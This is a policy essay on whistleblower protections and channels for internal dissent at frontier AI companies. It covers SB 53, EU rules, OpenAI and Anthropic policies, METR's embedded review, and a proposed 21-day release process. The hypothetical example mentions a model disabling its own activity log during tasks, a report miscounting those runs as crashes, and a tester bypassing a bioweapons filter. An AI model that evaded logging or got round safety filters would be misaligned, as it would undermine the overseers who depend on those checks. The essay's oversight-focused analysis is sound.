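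OpenAI opened an anonymous line for staff in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). For a time, it invited current employees to raise concerns while its contracts discouraged former employees from doing so in public. Employees who expected to leave one day had reason to consider both the invitation and the contracts.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these focus on illegal activity, while the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to make four commitments:

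- to enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risk
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as people protect trade secrets
- not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The first three would protect the engineer, since none requires her to allege a violation. She needs the fourth only if she wants to reveal a secret. It is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other routes have failed.

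### California's SB 53

In June 2025, an expert group convened by California's governor named whistleblower protection as a key way to make AI companies more transparent (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). That September, the state enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and places additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

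SB 53 protects two groups of whistleblowers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can report a suspected violation of the law, including a false public statement about catastrophic risk or a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model that escapes control and injures someone, are "covered employees". They can also report a danger that involves no violation.

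The danger must be "specific and substantial" and must result from a catastrophic risk. By this the law means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
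- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The engineer has a good claim under SB 53 because her job is testing for dangerous abilities, and biological weapons are among the risks the law covers. If her belief is reasonable, the law protects her when she tells the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or her own manager. It also bars contracts that would prevent her from doing so (statute text, FindLaw). But the law gives no figure for how likely a harm must be. A court might decide that a 3% chance of many deaths is a substantial danger, or it might accept the company's estimate of 0.3%.

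Others with the same worry would have less protection. A contractor who ran the same tests would generally get none, although developers often use contractors for this work. A product designer who read the results might not count as a covered employee. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises that definition as narrow, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks courts could read it to include anyone who works on information security. The law would not protect the engineer herself if she were worried about a chatbot that flatters vulnerable users, or about a cyberattack that a person directs with the model's help.

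Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the person reporting monthly updates and inform the board every quarter. An employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she has a claim against the company for punishing her only if she had "reasonable cause" for her belief. Early warnings are often poorly supported, so an employee who raises one honestly could use the channel properly and still have no protection under this law if her identity leaks.

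The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial sum for a large developer. A lawsuit is a more serious threat because the employee can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation, and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer.

Under SB 53, the engineer is also more certain to be protected if she accuses the company of breaking its own framework than if she says its risk estimate is too low. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise her to make the accusation. Her colleagues would then have to defend their honesty as well as their calculations, and a disagreement they could have settled with another test might become a legal case.

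### Europe and the federal bill

Two sets of European rules apply to the large developers. The first is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), signatories must allow "challenge of risk decisions" inside the company and give their risk staff independence and incentives to estimate risk correctly. They also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

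The code comes closer than SB 53 to protecting disagreement alone. The engineer doesn't need to report a violation or hold a particular job title, and the code sets no threshold of 50 casualties. However, the promise not to retaliate covers only what she tells the authorities, not the internal challenges to executives that the code encourages. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its legal duties.

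The second set of rules is the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which gives employees protection they can enforce in court. According to the timetable Kodama and Chen describe, it has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, for people whose contracts fall under EU law. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models the same month. The directive protects people who report breaches, so the engineer would have to argue that a company that underestimates a risk has failed in its duty to assess it. This argument is reasonable, but she again has to turn her disagreement into an accusation. The directive would not protect an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract.

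Six senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 and sent it to a committee the same day. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a tracking page updated in June 2026, lists no action since then. The bill would let employees take concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with double the pay they had lost.

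The U.S. Senate bill, which Congress has not yet passed, would cover "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations". The second category includes a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The engineer could argue that releasing the model is such a failure. She would not need to work in a risk role or show that more than 50 people might be hurt, so the bill would protect more people than SB 53 does.

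### The two company policies

Where the law leaves gaps, employees depend on their company's own rules. OpenAI revised its *Raising Concerns Policy* in January 2026. In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on reporting noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it tests and safeguards dangerous models. Anthropic updated the reporting policy in March 2026, so some clauses may differ from those AIWI described in December. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scored both companies' arrangements in late 2025, before OpenAI's revision and Anthropic's reporting policy came out.

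| Clause | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that a model or product could cause harm | Suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy; unpublished policies deal with other violations |
| Who may report | Employees, contractors and others who work for the company | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
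| Recipients | For safety, ordinary meetings first, then Compliance, which may involve senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report is about that officer |
| Anonymity | A line that allows anonymous messages in both directions | An anonymous reporting tool from NAVEX, an outside firm |
| External reporting | Staff may go to any authority without telling the company; leaks to the media count as misconduct | Full marks from the Future of Life Institute in 2025 for informing staff of outside routes |
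| Feedback | Deadlines for misconduct reports; for anonymous safety concerns, a notice when the review ends | No marks from the Future of Life Institute in 2025 for feedback within three months |
| Retaliation | A ban that covers dismissal, demotion and deliberate isolation, but not "honest feedback or performance management" | A statement that the law protects internal reports of noncompliance, and a promise to monitor and review how well the company follows the policy |

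As written, OpenAI's policy protects an engineer who raises a safety concern that she reasonably believes needs further attention. The policy lists "insufficient mitigations" and emerging risks from new abilities as examples. She doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule or that the harm would be catastrophic, and she loses protection only for concerns that she knows to be false or misleading.

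She has little recourse if OpenAI breaks its promise. AIWI found no binding language that would make the protection enforceable beyond what the law already requires. The exclusion for performance management is reasonable, because raising an objection shouldn't make someone impossible to criticise, but it gives a hostile manager an obvious way to disguise a punishment. If Compliance decides that the right people have already considered her concern, she cannot appeal under the policy.

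Anthropic's published policy does not clearly protect her. She may agree that the company ran every test its safety policy required but think it drew the wrong conclusion. To use the policy, she would have to describe a bad judgement as noncompliance. Her report would then go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose judgement was the main basis for Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If she disputes that judgement, she needs the route to the president, and the policy should state that disagreeing with the officer's conclusion is enough reason to use it.

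Anthropic may protect such disagreements under its other policies. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each 8 out of 10 for protecting reports of inadequate risk management, including pressure to deploy a model despite worrying levels of risk. But an employee deciding whether to speak up needs to be able to find the rule that protects her.

### What the outside scores measure

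The institute scored eight companies on a scale from 0 to 10. These are the results for the five American ones:

| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
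| Overall average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The differences among the top three are too small to matter, and some of the scores are out of date. Anthropic got 0 for making its policy accessible because it had not yet published one. OpenAI got 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, but its January policy sets a shorter deadline for reports of misconduct. The more useful result is that all the companies did far better at inviting reports than at investigating them. No company got any points for letting people appeal, training staff or measuring whether its system worked.

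AIWI's assessment of OpenAI is more recent, from 27 January 2026. AIWI found that OpenAI's new policy at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical, and called the policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI developer. It also found no explicit commitment to some of SB 53's requirements, such as monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly reports to directors, though OpenAI may do these things anyway because the law requires them. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish such policies and had discussed its recommendations with OpenAI, so it was partly judging how far the company had taken its advice.

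Both organisations scored documents, which is not enough because a company may not follow its written rules. The Coast Guard found glaring disparities between OceanGate's written safety rules and what it did. A better measure would be what happens to people after they object. OpenAI may contact some reporters 30 to 45 days after closing a misconduct investigation to ask about retaliation, but it describes no similar check for safety concerns. That check would also be too early to catch a missed promotion if the company decides promotions once a year. The Future of Life Institute looked for at least 12 months of monitoring and found it at none of the eight companies.

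A company could compare the pay, promotions and departures of people who objected with those of similar colleagues over two years. It would need a fair number of objectors to learn much. If 20% of similar colleagues are promoted in that time, a group of 10 objectors has an 11% chance of getting no promotions even without retaliation. For a group of 30, the chance is about 0.1%, so the board should ask for an explanation if none of them is promoted. The comparison would miss people who objected anonymously because they feared retaliation.

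## Fitting dissent into an AI developer's release process

A company can protect dissenters and still hear from them too late, so its release process has to specify when staff give their views, who reads them and what happens next. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on parts of this, and both now let outside assessors work inside the company.

### What the developers' own rules require

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires the company to seek criticism of its risk reports. Subject experts write a draft, and Anthropic then asks staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy. After approving the report, they send it and the internal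 feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors.

The board therefore normally learns of a disagreement after the executives have made their decision. The exception is when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals would impose similar risks anyway, in which case the board and the trust must both approve the report. The policy does not require anyone to answer or publish the feedback, and an objection causes a delay only if the executives choose to wait.

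Timing is another weakness. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each release. If it launches a much more capable model in between, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy describes the feedback procedure only for the regular reports. A tester who distrusts a model released in May might not be formally asked for her opinion until July.

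Anthropic shares the unredacted assessment with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with everyone who has regular clearance. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy, and since February 2026 they have been able to make informal inquiries about possible breaches, according to Anthropic (2026). These inquiries should help staff who are unsure whether a concern counts as a breach.

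Anthropic has sometimes published more than the current policy requires. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report with a signed internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and an outside review by METR. METR had seen an unredacted draft of the internal review, so it could check whether any criticism had been removed before publication. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section with Claude's review of the risk assessment, so a company can probably publish comments from its staff too.

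At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises and leadership decides. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework lets employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive information, but employees have to know a review is under way to ask about it. OpenAI has been revising the framework since August 2026, so this right may change.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
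|---|---|---|
| Must the company seek disagreement? | Yes, on each risk report | It invites concerns in meetings and launch reviews |
| Does it keep a record? | The feedback travels with the report | The advisory group's reasoning, and concerns that reach Compliance |
| Must someone answer? | No | Compliance checks unresolved concerns, with no deadline |
| Must it publish the disagreement? | No | No |
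| Can disagreement delay a release? | Only if the executives decide to wait | Only if leadership decides to wait |

Google, as a signatory of the European Code of Practice, must allow staff to challenge risk decisions. This doesn't by itself require Google to ask for challenges, wait for them, or record, answer or publish them. Google has also accepted some outside scrutiny. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google and the other participating companies each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Google among the companies that signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. Outside evaluators can find faults that staff have missed, but their involvement doesn't ensure that Google listens to its own engineers.

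### Assessors inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

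This gives a worried engineer someone to talk to who doesn't report to her managers. She doesn't have to allege a violation, and the METR team can compare what she has seen with data from elsewhere in the company. METR can publish its findings, but it can't stop a release or make an executive answer her.

OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, each organisation studies particular questions. METR, for instance, examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce looks for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo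 must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Someone who is afraid of her manager is unlikely to use a route that may begin with the company learning she wants to talk. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, which is a fair aim, but it works better for facts than for judgements, because neither OpenAI nor Apollo can easily confirm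 a remark like "these tests were too easy".

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) finds that the arrangement falls far short of the standard of independence for bank examiners, since METR's access depends on company policy. Critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment for its work, but it receives access and free use of models from the companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

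### What METR found in November

Four METR researchers had already spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic under a separate agreement. They read the public and private versions of the August risk report, examined other internal data and interviewed employees. On 5 November METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in AI development at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

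Anthropic's policy required it to collect internal feedback on the August report before approving it. If nobody who commented noticed the understatement, the company needs a better way to find people with the relevant evidence. If some did and the executives disagreed with them, a duty to answer their comments would have helped more. Outsiders can't tell which happened because Anthropic doesn't have to publish the feedback.

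METR's finding about the August report is not conclusive. Its researchers collected data until late October, so they knew things the report's writers could not have known in the summer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check METR's interpretation. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted this drawback in a reply carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would show others how to go faster, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

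The depth of access probably mattered a great deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had assessed another part of the August report for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of it. A reviewer who sees only the report can test its reasoning but is unlikely to find evidence that the writers left out. Zvi noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

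Outside review also takes time. When Anthropic's policy requires it, the reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment. Internal dissent can come sooner because the people with the evidence already work at the company.

### A release in 21 days

Suppose a developer wants to release a model in three weeks. It will accept at most a 1% chance that the release contributes to serious harm within a year. It defines serious harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The developer picks 30 people who have access to the model: 15 who ran the model's tests or built its safeguards, and 15 drawn at random from other users. An organiser with no stake in the launch date runs the process.

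| Days | What happens | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | All 30 receive the draft risk report and the test logs | Each spends at least a day working with the model |
| 6 | Each sends in a sealed estimate of the chance of serious harm | It includes reasons, and any evidence that colleagues may not have seen |
| 7–9 | All 30 see every estimate and reason, without names, and estimate again | Managers do not reveal their own views |
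| 10–12 | Anyone on the staff can write a dissent | People may sign it or send it through an intermediary |
| 13–16 | The report's writers answer each dissent in writing | Where a test could settle the point, they run it |
| 17 | Dissenters state whether the answer satisfies them, and all 30 estimate again | The first estimates stay on file |
| 18–20 | The executive and the board read the dissents beside the answers | Nobody edits or summarises either |
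| 21 | The executive releases or holds the model | She signs her reasons |

On day 6, eight people put the chance of serious harm at 0.1%, nine at 0.5% and seven at 1%. The other six put it at 6%, 8%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 25%. The median is 0.5% and the mean is 2.8%.

The reasons are more useful than either average. The four people who estimated between 6% and 10% have all read the same log, which shows that in 3 of 40 long tasks the model switched off its own activity record before finishing. The draft report counted those runs as crashes. The person at 15% is an engineer who got past the model's biological-weapons filter after six hours. The person at 25% thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, and gave between 20% and 30% for each of the last five models. The six high estimates therefore rest on two separate pieces of evidence and one general opinion, which may be correct but is weak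 evidence about this model.

Most of the other 24 had not noticed either fault. After they read about both, the median rose to 2% on day 9. If the company had asked only once, it would have reported a reassuringly low median from a group that mostly didn't know the two most important facts.

The developer receives three dissents by day 12. Engineers repair the first fault and repeat the long tasks 200 times without seeing it again. If the model still switched off its record in 7.5% of runs, as before, the chance of that result would be less than one in a million. The fault could still occur in up to 1.5% of runs, at 95% confidence, and a model that recognises the test might behave better in it than elsewhere. The four people who raised the problem lower their estimates to 1%.

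The second dissent is harder to settle. The report's writers answer that the company's account monitoring would catch anyone who attacked the filter for six hours. The 24 accept this and return to their first estimates. The engineer stays at 15%, replying that an attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts and nobody has tested the monitoring against that. The third dissenter stays at 25%, and the writers ask him what evidence about a particular model would change his mind.

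### What each rule would do

| Rule for releasing the model | Day 6 | Day 17 |
|---|---|---|
| The median is no higher than 1% | 0.5%: release | 0.5%: release |
| The mean is no higher than 1% | 2.8%: hold | 1.9%: hold |
| A majority puts the risk at 1% or less | 24 to 6: release | 28 to 2: release |
| Nobody puts the risk above 5% | Six do: hold | Two do: hold |
| Fewer than five people put the risk above 5% | Six do: hold | Two do: release |
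| Every dissent that names a missing test has led to the test, or to a signed reason for going without it | Too early to apply | One test missing: hold, or sign |

A minority can barely move the median. If 14 of the 30 were certain of disaster and the other 16 stayed at or below 1%, the company would still release the model. The mean has the opposite fault, because one person who writes anything above 30% can push it over the limit alone. A rule that lets any high estimate stop a release would have let the man who always writes 20% or more block the last five models.

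Counting high estimates works better as an alarm than as a final test. Suppose each person had a 25% chance of giving an estimate above 5% before a misjudged release, and a 5% chance before a sound one. If the 30 people judged independently, at least five estimates would exceed 5% before about 90% of misjudged releases and fewer than 2% of sound ones. Real colleagues share evidence, so the alarm would be less accurate. On day 17 the count falls to two, so using it as the final test would let the release go ahead although nobody has tested the engineer's objection.

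The last rule catches this case because it depends on what she found rather than on how many people agree with her. Testing the monitoring would take ten days, and at $10 million a week, the wait would cost about $14 million. Suppose the executive thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the test reveals a hole, and that such a hole would raise the chance of serious harm by five percentage points. Waiting and repairing any hole would then lower the overall chance of serious harm by half a percentage point, which is worth $14 million if serious harm would cost more than $2.8 billion. A biological attack that killed thousands of people would easily cost more than that.

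She could also release the model on day 21 with biological questions blocked for everyone except vetted users, and run the test in the meantime. If she launches without either precaution, she has to give her reasons in a signed statement, and the board reads the engineer's own words before the launch. Under Anthropic's policy, the board usually sees the feedback only after approval.

### Objections to the process

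Much of this three-week process can run alongside other launch preparations. If each of the 30 people spends two days on it, at $2,000 a day, the company pays $120,000. Holding the release is the expensive part, and the process leads to a hold only when somebody has found a problem. An urgent security fix may need a shorter version, with estimates on the first day and signed answers on the third. The 21 days should also start before a model goes into wide use inside the company.

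Executives may worry more about leaks. "One in five staff at AI company expects disaster" would make a damaging headline, even if four of the six who expected it had read the same log and the engineers had since fixed the fault. In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed access to the unredacted report, which it had previously promised to everyone with regular clearance. It cited highly sensitive information and the company's growth as reasons. But restricting access makes errors more likely to go unnoticed. If each reader has an independent 1% chance of spotting a particular error, the chance that at least one of them catches it is 87% with 200 readers and only 26% with 30. A company can circulate the estimates and reasons widely and keep the instructions for defeating a filter in a restricted annex.

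Written dissents can end up in court, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro. A file of dissents that executives brushed aside would help a plaintiff. But worried employees write emails anyway, and a company can defend itself more easily if it answered and tested a dissent than if it ignored an email. Sending every dissent through lawyers to keep it privileged would be a poor solution, because assessors might never see the disagreements they most need to read. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, has no access to privileged material.

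The argument about competitors is harder to answer. A careful company that holds back its models may lose ground to a careless one, and the world may be no safer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The current version drops that general promise, citing competitors' behaviour, but still promises delay in some cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead.

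A 2% risk should not be recorded as 0.5%, even if competition may be a good reason to release the model anyway. The organiser should therefore ask people for the chance of harm separately from whether they would release. An engineer who answers "3%, and yes, because a rival will launch something worse next month" gives the executive both the risk estimate and the argument for release that she needs. She can then dispute the argument without pretending that the risk is lower.

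Staff who own shares have a reason to underestimate the danger. Suppose an engineer holds $2 million in shares, a launch would raise their value by 5%, and a disaster would make them worthless. She would gain $100,000 from a successful launch and lose $2 million in a disaster, so on financial grounds alone she should favour any launch with less than about a 5% chance of disaster, which is five times the company's limit. She may well put safety ahead of her own finances, but the company shouldn't depend on that. It can also ask people without a financial interest for estimates. Anthropic already applies this standard to the outside reviewers of its risk reports, and embedded assessors could take part on the same terms.

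The estimates also depend on who works at the company. People who think nobody should build such models seldom join an AI company, and some who come to think so leave, as Jacob Coxon did. Safety teams may attract people who worry more than average. These biases push the estimates in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large they are. Picking the 30 by role or at random avoids the further bias of relying on volunteers, but it can't correct for who joined the company. A change in one person's estimates over time is more informative than their level. When someone who usually writes 0.2% writes 6%, the executive should find out why before she reads anything else.

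### Testing whether it works

A company can follow all of these steps and still have a process that achieves little. Response times are the easiest thing to measure, but they can mislead. If the writers answer nine small complaints within a day and a serious one a week after the launch, the median response time is still at most a day. The board should instead check what share of dissents were answered before the decision, and read the slowest answer in full.

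To find out whether people know the route for raising concerns, the organiser can ask 100 randomly chosen staff and contractors whom they would contact tonight about a failed safeguard. "My manager" is a reasonable answer unless the manager is the one who dismissed the problem. If 60 people name the right person, the share among all staff and contractors is probably between 50% and 70%, which is too low for a company that releases a model every few weeks.

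The board should also know what dissent has changed. Counting only cancelled launches would miss most of its effects, since an objection more often leads to an extra test, a stronger safeguard or a later date. It would be suspicious if objections never changed anything. If 17% of objections concerned misjudged decisions, as in the earlier example, the chance that none of 30 independent objections did would be about 0.4%. A target for the number of changes would be a mistake, because teams could meet it by leaving easy faults in the draft for reviewers to find.

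Comparing the pay and promotions of dissenters with those of similar colleagues takes a couple of years. A quicker sign is whether their managers put them forward for the next review. If the engineer who got past the filter is no longer testing filters six months later, somebody should ask her why.

The most direct test is to plant a concern. A board member and a tester agree on one, and the tester reports it to her team leader, for instance that a safeguard failed in 4 of 50 attempts. The board member keeps a dated copy of the exact words to compare with what reaches the executive. If "4 of 50" arrives as "minor filter issues", the company has found the layer at which its warnings lose their meaning. Planting an error in the draft report instead tests whether any of the 30 reviewers notices it.

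Such tests take work and use up some trust, so the company should tell staff in advance that it runs a few each year, and should reveal each one before the release decision. It should not punish a manager who softened the message, since other managers would then learn to guard against tests rather than to pass on warnings. Even if all 12 planted concerns arrived intact, the process could still be losing up to 22% of such concerns, at 95% confidence. Real concerns may be lost more often, because the employees who raise them may be afraid, while a tester following a script has no reason to be.
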